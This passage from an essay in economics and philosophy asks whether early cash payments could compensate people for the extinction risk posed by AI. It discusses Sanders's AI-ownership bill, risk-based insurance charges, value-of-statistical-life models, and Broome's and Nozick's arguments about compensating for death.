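Sanders's bill goes further than either, since the fund could never sell its stock. Roll Call reports that the yearly payout would have to come from the companies' dividends, and that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms are not profitable. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share of a given class, so if the fund owned half of each company and needed $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion. The fund's $7 trillion value reflects profits that investors expect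 far in the future, but its payout would depend on current profits, so Americans might receive much less than $1,000 in the first years.

Letting the fund sell 5% of its stock each year to pay people early would solve that problem. But the sales would come to $350 billion a year, more than four times the record $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised, and would push share prices down. As the fund sold shares, the public would also gradually lose the votes that Sanders wants it to have in the companies.

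### Why the money has to come from today's economy

Marta could sell her share because Jonas had $80 to spare. If everyone in the world received a share on the same day and wanted to sell it that day to spend the money, there would be very few buyers. The price would fall until people with spare money were willing to buy, and sellers would receive no more in total than those buyers paid.

This is because trading claims on future output changes who gets today's goods but can't add to them. Nobody in 2026 can live in a house that robots will build in 2045 or take a medicine that AI has yet to discover. When Marta sells her claim, the food and housing she pays for come out of what the world produces now, and Jonas consumes or invests less.

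An early payment therefore moves present resources from one group to another, even when it is called a share of AI's future wealth. Who pays depends on the scheme. Donors fund the AI Dividend. SpaceX plans to create new shares for the children, so its existing shareholders will own a slightly smaller part of the company. Under Sanders's bill, the owners of AI companies would lose half their stock. If a government paid out of general taxes, taxpayers would bear the cost, including many who own no AI stock and face the same risk as everyone else.

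Moving money from shareholders to the poor can still raise total well-being, and the world can also consume somewhat more now by investing less. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its IPO and an accompanying private sale. It plans to spend part of this on computing power and infrastructure. If investors had instead divided that sum equally among the world's people, each would have received just under $15. The economy would also have to produce more of what people would buy with the money. An electrician can wire a clinic instead of a data centre, but a chip factory can't produce food. A sudden large payment could therefore partly raise prices instead of output, particularly for food and housing, until producers caught up.

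One country can exceed the limit for a while by importing more than it exports and paying the difference in shares or debt, but the world as a whole can't, because it has nobody to import from.

### Collecting money early and paying it out early

Whether a payment is early depends only on when the scheme pays people, which can be long after it collects from AI companies.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money until an agreed condition is met. A government could require a developer to put $10 billion into escrow before training a new model. If the model injured people, they could claim from that money, and if twenty years passed safely, the developer would get it back. This would solve one of the problems behind the Risk Compensation Principle, that whoever caused the harm may be unable to pay. But it would not be an early payment, because the people at risk would receive nothing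 until someone was hurt, and if everyone died, the money would never be paid out. To make it an early payment, the government would have to release the money to the people at risk, for example at $500 million a year, and the developer would have to give up any right to it.

Insurance premiums raise the same question of timing, and they also affect how developers behave. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that costs $500 billion. An insurer would have to charge at least $500 million to cover the expected loss. If the developer could halve that chance with more testing, it would save $250 million in premiums, so the premium works as a tax on risk. A law requiring developers to buy this insurance would give them a reason to be careful before an accident happened.

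An insurer covering accidents that people survive has to keep most of the premium to pay claims. After extinction there would be no claimants and no insurer, so a private company could sell cover against it for almost nothing and never have to honour it. Only a public authority could set a serious price. It would never have to pay a claim either, so it could distribute all the money at once to the people facing the risk. A sensible scheme might therefore hold the part of the charge that covers survivable accidents in reserve and distribute the part that covers extinction.

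The weak point is the difficulty of setting the charge. Insurers price car insurance using data from millions of past crashes, but no such data exists for extinction. The forecasting panel's median estimate was five times higher for rapid AI progress than for slow progress, so the charge could vary as widely, and developers would lobby for the lower figure.

A government could also pay people first and collect the money later. It could borrow from investors today, send the money to everyone, and repay the debt in the 2040s by taxing AI profits. The lenders would provide the resources now and be repaid only if the world survived, which puts them in Jonas's position. Future taxpayers would owe the debt even if AI profits turned out small. A voluntary promise like the Windfall Clause would be poor security for such a loan, because it might never bring in any money.

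### Whether the funding would speed AI up or slow it down

The source of the money can affect the catastrophic risk. A cash tax or premium would leave an AI company with less to spend on chips, so it would tend to slow development, at least for companies that couldn't easily borrow to make up the difference. A premium based on risk would slow riskier development more, since a developer could reduce it by testing longer or by not building the most dangerous systems.

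A tax paid in stock takes no cash from a company up front, but Sanders's tax would still discourage some people from funding start-ups. It would also apply to new companies once their AI sales reached $200 million, so investors would have to expect to lose half of their stake if the company succeeded. Dividends of $700 billion a year would leave the large companies with less to spend on data centres, and the commission could vote against decisions it thought dangerous.

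Recipients who sell their shares may also slow development a little. A sale from one person to another doesn't change how much cash the company has. But if millions of people sell, the share price falls, and the company raises less from any new shares it issues. Anthropic's prospectus warns that heavy selling after the lock-ups end could have this effect.

Public ownership can also weaken the incentive to restrain AI companies. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* objects that the bill would tie taxpayers to the companies' success, including whatever harm the companies did to achieve it. If a household's yearly cheque rises with AI profits, a pause in development costs that household money. DeHaven worries that the government could not stay neutral while regulating companies in which it held a stake. Legal experts told NPR that shareholder pressure may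 already cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model, and Sanders's bill would make every American a kind of shareholder.

It is hard to predict which of these effects would be stronger under Sanders's bill. The commission would have enough votes to slow a company down, but its members would know that doing so might shrink the next payout. A charge on risk avoids that conflict as long as it raises money only while dangerous work continues and nobody depends on the payments for a living. People who did depend on them would also stand to lose money when the danger fell.

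## How large an early payment would have to be

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. They use a figure that economists call the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 drivers would each pay $1,000 for a crash barrier that removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the barrier would save one of them, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure only scales up what they would pay to avoid a small risk, and doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for $10 million.

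The economist Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. The sum is large because avoiding the risk improves a person's chance of living all the years they have left.

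Jones estimates how much a country should spend on making AI less dangerous. He notes that the United States gave up almost 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending 15.8% of output every year until then would be worthwhile and would cut the risk to 0.67%. Because nobody knows how well safety spending works, Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The average result was 8.1% of output a year, but in a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

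These estimates measure what people would pay to prevent a risk, but the $100,000 is also a first guess at how large an early payment for a 1% risk would have to be. Spread over a five-year spending window, it comes to $20,000 a year. That is probably too low, because people usually want more money to give up safety than they would pay to get it.

### Why people want more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it

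*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give for a small cut in her risk of death, and *willingness to accept* is the least she would take for a small increase. *Life and Death Choices*, a chapter of a textbook on welfare economics, derives a value of life from each by dividing the sum by the change in risk. If a woman would pay at most $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk but would want at least $300 to take one on, the two values are $9 million and $30 million. Willingness to accept is the right measure for early payment because developers are increasing people's risk of death.

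Standard economic theory predicts that, when the change in risk is small, the amount people want for accepting extra risk will differ by only a few percent from what they would pay for extra safety. Surveys often find a much bigger gap, even for things as ordinary as coffee mugs. Guria, Leung and colleagues (2005), in *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life*, describe a New Zealand survey that asked people to imagine moving to one of two areas. One had the road risks they were used to. In the other, everyone in the household was 20% more likely to die or be injured on the roads, but living there cost less. A computer started with a saving of $20, $100 or $400 a year and raised or lowered it after each answer. The survey found a very large difference between the two amounts.

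Guria and colleagues discuss four explanations. Safety may have no close substitute. People may mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. They may find the question strange and answer cautiously, as if bargaining, or name an impossible sum in protest. Or they may have no settled view and form one while answering. If either of the first two explanations is right, people really need the higher sum. If the sum instead reflects how people answer surveys, the payer has less reason to trust it.

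Experiments have had mixed results. In one, people bid repeatedly in an auction over drinking something foul-tasting but harmless, and most of the gap disappeared as they lowered the payment they demanded. In another, the gap vanished for a candy bar but persisted for a small risk of food poisoning. The risk of an AI catastrophe is more like the risk of food poisoning than like a candy bar, and people can't learn what price to put on it through practice.

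When the risk is large, a simpler cause is also that a person can't pay more than she has, while there is no limit on how much she might need to receive.

### A model of the payment

Suppose Marta, who received $10,000 in the earlier example, normally spends $50,000 a year. Call her yearly spending *c* and the well-being she gets from a year of it *u*(*c*), on a scale where being dead counts as zero. She has a spending window of *T* years, and at the end of it she faces a probability *p* of dying in the catastrophe. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth *V* to her. During the window she receives an extra *y* every year and spends all of it. The payment compensates her in advance if

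*T* × [*u*(*c* + *y*) − *u*(*c*)] ≥ *p* × *V*.

The left side is the extra well-being she is sure to get during the window, and the right side is the well-being she can expect to lose.

As in the earlier calculation about saving, assume that each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her well-being, which makes *u* a logarithmic function. Set *u*(*c*) at 5, the window at five years, and her life afterwards at forty years, so that *V* is 40 × 5 = 200. The smallest payment that satisfies the condition is then

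*y* = $50,000 × (e^(40*p*) − 1).

With the choice of 5, the total payment over the five years for a very small risk is *p* × 200 × $50,000, or *p* × $10 million, which fits the official American figure. Choosing 5 also makes a year of Marta's life worth five times what she spends in a year, close to the ratio of six that *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) takes as typical of the United States.

The same formula for well-being gives the most Marta would pay to remove the risk.

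| Risk of death | Most she would pay each year to remove it | Least she would need each year to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,960 | $2,040 |
| 1% | $16,500 | $24,600 (0.49 times her spending) |
| 5% | $43,200 | $319,000 (6.4 times) |
| 10% | $49,100 | $2.68 million (54 times) |

At a risk of 0.1%, the two sums differ by about 4%, much as standard theory predicts. To avoid a 10% risk, she would give up nearly all her spending, but to accept it she would need 54 times her normal spending. The gap grows because she can pay only what she has, while each extra dollar she receives does her less good than the one before. In the model, she is neither irrational nor especially afraid of losses.

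For the same reason, multiplying a risk by $10 million gives misleading answers when the risk is large. At 10% it gives $1 million, or $200,000 a year, which is less than a thirteenth of what Marta needs. In a similar example from *Life and Death Choices*, a man whose value of a statistical life is $1 million would want $11 million for his heirs in exchange for certain death. The philosopher Broome, in *Trying to value a life*, uses gaps of this kind to object to pricing death through risk.

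A payment of $1,000 a year, about what Sanders's bill might pay each American, would compensate Marta for a risk of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The forecasting panel's estimate of 1% by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly is about 20 times that risk. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5%, with no date attached, is about 100 times that risk.

### The highest risk that money can compensate

If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a large enough payment can make up for any risk. Even certain death after five years could be offset by about $10²² a year, roughly 100 million times the world's current annual output. A sum that large suggests something is wrong with the formula. Once Marta has the better flat, the visits to her sister, good doctors and as much free time as she likes, it is hard to see what another million dollars could add to her year.

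A formula that puts a ceiling on well-being may be more realistic. Let *u* = 6 − 1/*c*, with *c* now measured in units of $50,000. Marta's present spending still gives her 5 a year. Doubling it gives her 5.5, and no amount of money can bring her to 6, so five years of unlimited spending would add less than 5 to her total well-being. Her expected loss is 200*p*, which is at least 5 when the risk is 2.5% or higher, so at those risks no payment is large enough to make up for it.

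The required payment becomes very large well before that point. Marta would need $33,300 a year for a 1% risk, $200,000 for 2% and $1.2 million for 2.4%. A payment of $1,000 a year still covers a risk of about 0.05%, as it did without the ceiling. The two formulas give similar results for small risks, which are the ones economists can study through people's spending on safety. For a 5% risk, one formula gives a price of $319,000 a year and the other gives no price at all. Better estimates of the value of a statistical life would not show which formula is right.

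In general, the highest risk that money can compensate is

*T* × (the ceiling − *u*(*c*)) / *V*.

The limit depends heavily on how far Marta's present well-being is below the ceiling. Jones also tries a function in which the benefit of extra spending falls off more steeply. With the same starting point, that function would halve the gap and reduce the limit to 1.25%.

*The A.I. Dilemma* shows how much this assumption matters in a related problem. Jones calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year for those who survived. With nearly logarithmic well-being, it is 35%. With the kind of ceiling used for Marta, it is 4.9%, and even infinite consumption for every survivor would raise it only to 7.1%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that unless well-being has no ceiling, a planner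 acting for all of humanity would often prefer not to build transformative AI if it carried some unavoidable risk of extinction.

The idea that some risks are beyond compensation is older than the debate about AI. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, thought there was probably some risk short of certain death that no amount of money could make up for. In her model, a person can use her money only if she survives, so each dollar is worth less to her as the danger grows, and nothing if she is sure to die. Early payment avoids that problem because Marta spends the money before the outcome, but it is still limited by how much good money can do her in a few years.

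### How the window and the other assumptions change the answer

A longer window helps because Marta receives more payments, and because each one can be smaller, so she spends less of the money on things she hardly values.

| Spending window | Yearly payment for a 5% risk, with no ceiling | Highest risk money can compensate, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.1 billion | 0.5% |
| 5 years | $319,000 | 2.5% |
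| 10 years | $85,900 | 5% |
| 20 years | $32,400 | 10% |

In the table, Marta has forty years to lose after the window, however long it is. If she has 45 years left in total, a twenty-year window leaves only 25 of them at risk, and the yearly payment for a 5% risk falls to $18,300. Early payment is therefore much better suited to a danger decades away than to a close one. In the one-year case it is almost useless, and a payer who delays by a few years may lose most of what the money could have achieved.

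Age matters for the same reason. The six-year-old might have 75 years to live after a five-year window. At Marta's standard of living, compensating the child for a 5% risk would take about $2.1 million a year without a ceiling. With a ceiling, no sum could compensate the child for a risk above about 1.3%. An 85-year-old with five years to lose would need only $14,200 a year. Both calculations assume that the recipient can enjoy extra spending as much as Marta can, which is doubtful for a small child and may be for a frail 85-year-old.

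The model also leaves out discounting, which means counting later well-being for less than present well-being. If Marta discounts the future at 1% a year, as Jones's main case assumes, the years after the window count for less, and the payment for a 5% risk over five years falls from $319,000 to about $200,000 a year. A steeper discount would lower it further. However, the payer may not be justified in using such a discount, since someone who will die in five years loses the later years in full.

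Another assumption is that she spends all the money inside the window. If she could save some of it at no interest, she would need about $590,000 for a 5% risk instead of $1.6 million, because each dollar benefits her more when she spreads her spending over 45 years. But 86% of the $590,000 would be for the years after the window and, like Jonas's retirement fund, would benefit her only if she survived.

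Finally, *V* includes no gains from AI. If AI helped survivors live longer or get richer, Marta would have another reason to accept the risk, and the early payment could be smaller.

### Someone living on $1,000 a year

Suppose the mother of the girl in the Azerbaijani village lives on $1,000 a year and, like Marta, has a five-year window and forty years afterwards. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a payment of $1,000 a year would compensate Marta for a risk of 0.05% and the mother for a risk of about 8%, roughly 160 times as large.

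Part of the difference makes sense, because $1,000 does the mother about 35 times as much good as it does Marta. *Taking "All Men Are Created Equal" Seriously* (Courard-Hauri and Lauer, 2012) argues that poor people pay less for safety because they need each dollar more, so economists shouldn't read the lower values of a statistical life among poor people as evidence that they care less about their lives.

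The rest of the difference is troubling. Because the formula counts only spending, it values a year of the mother's life at 1.09 and a year of Marta's at 5. The mother's forty years come to 44 instead of 200, as if she had less than a quarter as much to lose by dying. The formula with a ceiling is worse. It values a year of her life at −44, which would make her death a gain, and it gives a negative value to the life of anyone who lives on less than $8,333 a year.

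We can't learn anything about the lives of poor people from these numbers, because they come from taking a formula that fits what Americans pay for safety and applying it at a fiftieth of Marta's spending, where that evidence no longer supports it. Linnerooth objected to treating the loss of a livelihood as if it were the loss of a life. Her model has a separate term for the joy of being alive, which can come from something that costs little, such as watching a sunset. A formula based on spending leaves out the daughter and friends in the mother's life.

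One remedy is to value everyone's remaining forty years equally, at 200, and use the logarithmic formula only for the benefit of extra money. The yearly $1,000 would then compensate the mother for a risk of about 1.7%. Compensating her for a 1% risk would take $492 a year, compared with $91 under the original formula, so a payer who wanted to save money would have a reason to choose the original.

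Equal values for life don't fully remove the awkwardness. Marta still needs $24,600 a year for the 1% risk, fifty times what the mother needs. A fund that fully compensated both women would pay Marta, the richer one, far more for bearing the same danger. If it paid them equal sums, the mother would get far more than Marta relative to what each needs. Most people would find equal sums fairer, and many would favour paying the mother more, which is the opposite of what the model's prices suggest.

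Willingness to accept therefore shows how far a given sum goes towards compensating each person, but it can't show how to divide a limited budget fairly. The legal scholar Sunstein argues that regulators should generally rely on cost-benefit analysis and adjust it for effects on welfare or for who gains and loses only in compelling cases, because those effects are hard to measure. That advice may suit a seat belt rule within one country, but a payment to the whole world looks like a compelling case for adjustment, because some people have fifty times as much to spend as others.

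Poverty may also change what people want from AI. Jones points out that people with very low consumption would be more willing to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living, and that rich people would be much less willing. If so, some of the people who are cheapest to compensate might need little persuading to accept the risk. This is a reason to be cautious about low prices, since a person who accepts a small sum for a grave risk may be doing so because she badly needs money.

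### What the AI industry could afford

The chipmaker Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. If it had shared all of that equally among the world's eight billion people, each would have received about $8. The $28.1 billion it returned to shareholders in the same period would have come to $3.50 each.

Four quarters like that one would bring in $261 billion, or $33 a year for each person. For Marta, that covers a risk of about 1 in 60,000. For the mother, with her life valued the same as Marta's, it covers a risk of about 0.08%. Paying everyone on earth $1,000 a year would cost $8 trillion, around thirty times Nvidia's annual profit at that rate.

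Higher profits would not be enough to fully compensate people in rich countries. Marta would need 49% more to spend to make up for a 1% risk, and so would everyone else at her standard of living. But a rich country can't raise everyone's consumption by half just by moving money among its residents. Fully compensating the average person there is not feasible for any risk close to the experts' estimates, whoever pays.

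An early payment could be large enough for very poor people. At $492 each, Nvidia's $261 billion could compensate about 530 million people living on $1,000 a year for a 1% risk, provided the money reached them and there were goods for them to buy. The logarithmic formula may exaggerate how much the money would help them, but they would still gain far more from it than Marta would.

Spending on safety competes for the same money. Reducing Marta's risk from 5% to 4% gives her two units of expected well-being, as much as she would get from an extra $24,600 a year for five years. The safety work would also protect everybody else, and its benefits wouldn't be limited by how much people can enjoy. Jones's calculations suggest that spending a lot on safety could be worthwhile, although they rest on guesses about how effective it would be. If the guesses are roughly right, a payer who cared only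 about people's expected well-being would fund safety before paying people like Marta, but might still send money to the very poor.

### Paying part of what people are owed

Even a partial payment matters. If a company floods a farmer's field and pays him a third of what he lost, it has wronged him less than if it had paid nothing, and it owes him less afterwards. The argument for early payment was only that people who bear the risk should receive something in return.

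Partial payments are also better value than full ones. With logarithmic well-being, Marta would need $319,000 a year to make up fully for a 5% risk, but $85,900 would make up for half of it. The first half costs a little over a quarter of the full amount because the first dollars do her the most good. With the ceiling, no sum could make up fully for a 5% risk, but $33,300 a year would still make up for a fifth of it.

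An affordable payment of $1,000 a year makes up for only 1% of what Marta stands to lose from a 5% risk. She would be right to take it, since it is enough for a few pleasant things each year, but a developer that has made up for a hundredth of her loss can't claim to have settled what it owes her. For the mother, with her life given the same value, the same payment makes up for about 35% of the loss, which is much harder to dismiss as a gesture.

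### Combining early payment with benefits for survivors

The payment can be much smaller if survivors also gain from AI. Let *B* stand for the extra well-being that Marta would get over the rest of her life if the world avoids catastrophe. She has a 1 − *p* chance of receiving it, so the condition becomes

*T* × [*u*(*c* + *y*) − *u*(*c*)] + (1 − *p*) × *B* ≥ *p* × *V*.

If AI raises what she can spend in each of her forty later years by 25%, then with logarithmic well-being, *B* is about 8.9. At a risk of 5%, her chance of receiving it is worth 8.5, and her expected loss is 10. The early payment has to supply only the remaining 1.5, and $17,800 a year is enough to do that.

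| What AI gives Marta if she survives | Yearly early payment for a 5% risk, no ceiling | The same, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $319,000 | No sum is enough |
| 10% more to spend each year | $129,000 | No sum is enough |
| 25% more to spend each year | $17,800 | $46,200 |
| Two more years of life | $5,300 | $5,600 |

With the ceiling, no early payment alone could compensate Marta for a 5% risk, but $46,200 a year is enough if her later life also improves modestly. She gains more from forty years of slightly higher spending, even allowing for the chance that she won't live to see them, than from five years of extravagance.

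Extra years of life are especially effective compensation because the limit on how much good extra money can do doesn't apply to them. Two more years at her present standard of living would almost make up for the 5% risk on their own, and ten more would make up for a 20% risk. Jones finds the same effect in *The A.I. Dilemma*. If AI halved the ordinary death rate as well as speeding up growth, the risk worth taking would rise from 4.9% to 29%, even with a ceiling on the value of consumption.

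Marta should count these benefits only if she can expect to receive them. If AI makes the world much richer but its owners keep the gains, *B* may be close to zero for her, and it could be negative if she loses her job. A binding promise such as the Windfall Clause could make a share of the later gains more certain and so reduce the early payment she needs.

But the early payment shrinks because more of Marta's compensation depends on her survival. If AI were going to double what she could spend after the window, that prospect alone would make up for any risk below about 12%. The condition would be met with no early payment, and Marta would have received nothing if the catastrophe killed her.

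## Whether money received before death can make up for death

The sums calculated so far are payments for a risk of death. In 1978 Broome argued that no sum can compensate a person for death itself, and that economists only appear to avoid this problem when they price the risk instead.

The argument starts from the compensation test, a common way of judging public projects. Suppose a government wants to build a reservoir. It asks everyone who would lose from the project the least money they would accept as full compensation, and everyone who would gain the most they would pay for it. If the total gains exceed the total losses, the gainers can compensate the losers in full and still have something left, so nobody has to end up worse off. Broome accepts this reasoning as long as the gainers actually pay.

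Suppose the work is going to kill one of the builders. He would accept no finite sum for this, because he can't use money once he is dead. Measured in money, his death is an infinite cost, so the reservoir fails the test however many people it would supply with clean water. Broome thinks it would be absurd to reject every such project, since one death can't outweigh everything else. The economist E. J. Mishan proposed a way to avoid this. Most projects slightly raise the risk of death for many people, rather than killing someone who can be named beforehand. People will accept finite sums for a slightly higher risk, and Mishan counted the total of those sums as the cost.

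### Pricing the risk instead of the death

Broome objects that a project will kill the same people whether or not anyone knows who they are, and that those people accept small payments only because they don't know they will be the ones to die. Suppose a computer has worked out whom the project will kill and has put the names in a sealed box. The project passes if the box stays shut, because everyone accepts a modest payment for a modest risk, but it fails if officials open the box, because the people on the list will refuse any sum.

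In another case, the victims' names will become available tomorrow. Officials can approve a project today that the same test would require them to reject tomorrow. Broome gives the example of a plan to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease that is fatal if untreated and that only a government laboratory can diagnose. If laboratory staff know who is ill but say nothing, the government can still compensate the patients cheaply.

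The method can also rank the worse of two projects higher. A project that will kill a thousand people nobody can name yet has a finite cost, while one that will kill a single person everyone can name has an infinite cost. And if people ignore a risk as small as 1 in 10 million, a country of 50 million could kill five people at random and record no cost. Linnerooth doubts that the public cares so much about names, and points out that a ship lost at sea arouses concern whether or not there is a passenger list.

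The $24,600 a year that Marta needed to offset a 1% risk adds 2 units to her well-being over five years. If the catastrophe happens, she loses the 200 units that the rest of her life is worth, and the money has made up for 1% of that loss. This share always equals the risk, so a payment that exactly offsets a 5% risk makes up for 5% of what a person loses by dying.

In each of Broome's cases somebody is certain to die, which is an important difference from the risk of an AI catastrophe. A project that is sure to kill a random 5% of the world's people has the same expected toll, 400 million, as one with a 5% chance of killing everybody. But in the first, the planner knows from the start that 400 million people will die without adequate compensation, while in the second there is a 95% chance that everyone keeps the money and nobody dies. Broome's remark that the government already knows somebody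 will be beyond compensation applies only to the first.

The sealed box example is harder to dismiss. Whether a particular AI system would kill everyone may depend on features it already has, which more testing could reveal. The answer would then be something like a slip in a sealed box that reads "everyone" or "no one", and a developer who launched without checking would be taking advantage of ignorance much as Broome's officials do. Broome also thinks it hardly matters whether anyone could currently remove the ignorance. Contractualists, who judge rules by what each person could reasonably reject, disagree among themselves about that claim.

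### Death after a delay

Broome's argument rests on the simplifying assumptions that death comes at once and that the victim can't leave the money to anyone. The first doesn't hold if people are paid early. If Marta has five years to spend her money, it does her some good, and the question becomes whether being rich for five years could make up for losing forty years of life.

*How to value a person's life* (Broome, 2022) suggests simply adding up a person's well-being over all the years of their life. Without the AI project, Marta would have 45 years at 5 units each, or 225 units. To match that total in five years, she would need 45 units a year, nine times what she has now. An absurdly large payment could achieve this under the logarithmic formula, but no payment could under the formula with a ceiling.

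A year nine times as good is hard to imagine. With the money, Marta could give up her job, move her sister into the flat upstairs and see any doctor she liked, but she would not have time to form a thirty-year friendship or see her niece grow up. Rich people's lives give some idea of what money can do, and they don't seem nine times as good as hers.

Suppose a billionaire offers Marta any sum she names, on condition that she dies painlessly on a fixed date five years from now. Most people with decades ahead of them would surely refuse. Yet the offer is much more generous than any early payment could be. The sum is unlimited, and because she knows the date, she can spend it all before then. Someone who dies in an AI catastrophe will have received far less, and probably won't have known to spend it quickly.

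Refusing could be a mistake, because Marta may be so afraid of death that she turns down a bargain that would be good for her. Adding up years may also be the wrong way to judge a life. Broome proposes it only as a default, and mentions other views on which a high peak counts for a great deal, or early years count for more than late ones. Someone who cares most about the peak might reasonably accept. Achilles, in the *Iliad*, must choose between a long obscure life and a short famous one, and many readers have understood the attraction of the second, though his fame depends on people continuing to tell his story.

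Some people could accept five comfortable years followed by death without holding an unusual view of life. An 85-year-old who expects to live six more years would lose only one, and the comfort might well be worth that. The trade might also be worth it for someone who expects decades of severe pain that money could relieve for a while but not cure. Money received before death can sometimes make up for dying when the person loses little they would have valued. It can't do so for most children or most healthy adults.

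It is also unclear when to judge whether compensation is full. Full compensation is supposed to leave a person no worse off in her own judgment, and Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks whether this means her judgment when the act occurs or when the money arrives. For a broken leg, the later judgment favours the person who caused the injury, because the victim has had time to recover. A later judgment counts against someone who causes a delayed death, since Marta might think the billionaire's terms fair on the first morning but by the last evening offer him everything she has left to call it off.

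### Money for the people left behind

People sometimes accept a deadly bargain, often for somebody else's sake. A father might take the billionaire's offer so he could pay for his daughter's heart operation. He would consider the money well worth having, even though he would spend almost none of it on himself.

Broome's second assumption leaves out cases like his. In ordinary accidents the assumption is usually false, and much of what the law treats as compensation for death goes to the living. Posner and Sunstein report in *Dollars and Death* that American courts focus on the income the person would have earned, and that in most states they award nothing for the lost enjoyment of life.

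Linnerooth finds it illogical to say that a bequest benefits a person after he has died. She suggests treating it as a benefit to him while he is alive, because he worries less about the people who depend on him. On that account, a father receives part of the value of his life insurance before he dies, just as he would with an early payment.

Extinction would remove even the comfort of leaving money to one's children. If the father believes that the catastrophe would kill his daughter too, a legacy for her can't ease his mind about it. If he doesn't believe it, he may feel reassured, but only because he is wrong about what the money can do. Broome's second assumption was a simplification, but extinction would make it literally true, since no heirs would remain. Early payment therefore gets around one of the two reasons why money can't compensate the dead, but in an extinction the other reason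 would apply to everyone.

### Acts that nobody can compensate

In his book, Nozick asks why a society should ever forbid a harmful act instead of allowing it whenever the person responsible fully compensates the victims. He observes that even this permissive rule would in effect forbid some acts, because nobody can make the required payment if an injury is beyond compensation. He doesn't say which injuries these are, and he sets the issue aside as difficult. If most people would rightly refuse the billionaire, killing someone with decades to live is a clear example of such an injury.

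If applied strictly, the rule would prohibit far more than AI development. Lorries kill people every year, and no haulage company can compensate the dead. The natural way to permit lorries is to say that the company owes people compensation only for the risk, which is Mishan's method again. Anyone who defends AI development as permissible if people are compensated must therefore either require compensation only for the risk, which invites Broome's objection, or require it for death itself, which would rule out development.

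Nozick's separate argument about fear applies even to injuries that money can compensate. A man who hears that his neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour lucky. If a stranger then tells the man that he may break the man's arm during the next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month jumping at noises. Most people frightened by such threats are never injured, so a rule that compensates only the injured gives them nothing.

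Early payment does better in this respect because it goes to everyone at risk. Nozick considers a person who announces an attack and pays everyone the announcement frightens, and he thinks almost no one could afford to do this. Cost is a problem for early payment too, because Marta's five years have to be unusually good and dread of how they may end would spoil part of them. She would therefore need more money than the earlier calculations allow. The payer could spare her the dread by playing down the danger, but then she would have less reason to spend the money before she might die.

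Even full compensation might be too little for the victim, because the person who caused the harm would keep the whole gain. Nozick thinks there is no reason to divide the benefits of an exchange that way, when two people bargaining in advance would usually have shared them.

### What failing the test does and doesn't prove

Broome's own reply to the puzzle is that the compensation test can show that a project is good, but not that it is bad. If the people who gain from a project can compensate everyone who loses, and do, the project is good. If they can't, it may still do more good than harm. For example, no money can compensate the two children killed by a vaccine that saves thousands, but a health service may still be justified in giving it.

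Broome uses an analogy with roses to explain why the infinite cost is less alarming than it sounds. Perhaps no number of roses would make up for a day of rain, but nobody would conclude that a fine day is infinitely valuable. Money is a poor measure of life and death in the same way that roses are a poor measure of weather. In Linnerooth's model, too, the loss of well-being from dying is finite, even though no sum of money makes up for it.

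This reply helps the developers more than it helps the case for paying people. The developers can argue that AI may cure diseases and end poverty, and that these benefits justify the risk. But then the benefits are the justification, and the developers can't also claim that the people who die were compensated for their deaths.

Other economists have defended pricing the risk. James Buchanan and Roger Faith replied to Broome that the only test of whether a project leaves everyone at least as well off is whether everyone it affects agrees to it. Usher (1985), in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, quotes their reply and agrees with them over Broome. On this view, if Marta knowingly accepts $24,600 a year for a 1% risk, nobody can say afterwards that the price was wrong. *Regulation, Compensation, and the Loss of Life* (2012) sides with Broome and argues that economists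 cannot meet the demand for compensation by judging it before the outcome is known and counting only the risk.

Unanimity is a poor defence for AI developers. They have asked hardly any of the people they put at risk, a single refusal would break it, and infants can't agree to anything. At most, Buchanan and Faith's reply defends bargains that people have actually made.

Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace the puzzle to adding up money. A life is identified, rather than statistical, when planners can name the person in danger. In their example, two people have equal wealth and no wish to leave money to anyone, and each person's expected well-being is their money multiplied by their chance of surviving. Each has $100,000 and would be sure to survive without a proposed project. The project gives each of them $40,000 and creates an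 average risk of death of 25%.

| | Neither knows who is in more danger | They know that one faces a 50% risk and the other none |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation the two need in total | $66,667 | $100,000 |
| What the project brings in | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Result of the test | Pass | Fail |
| Total expected well-being (200,000 without the project) | 210,000 | 210,000 |

The expected number of deaths and total well-being are the same in both columns. Only the amount of money differs, because a person who will probably die has less use for a dollar and so needs many more dollars in compensation. Hammitt and Treich therefore agree with Broome that the decision should not depend on whether anyone knows who will die. They propose weighting each person's compensation by how much good a dollar does that person, which removes the conflict between the columns.

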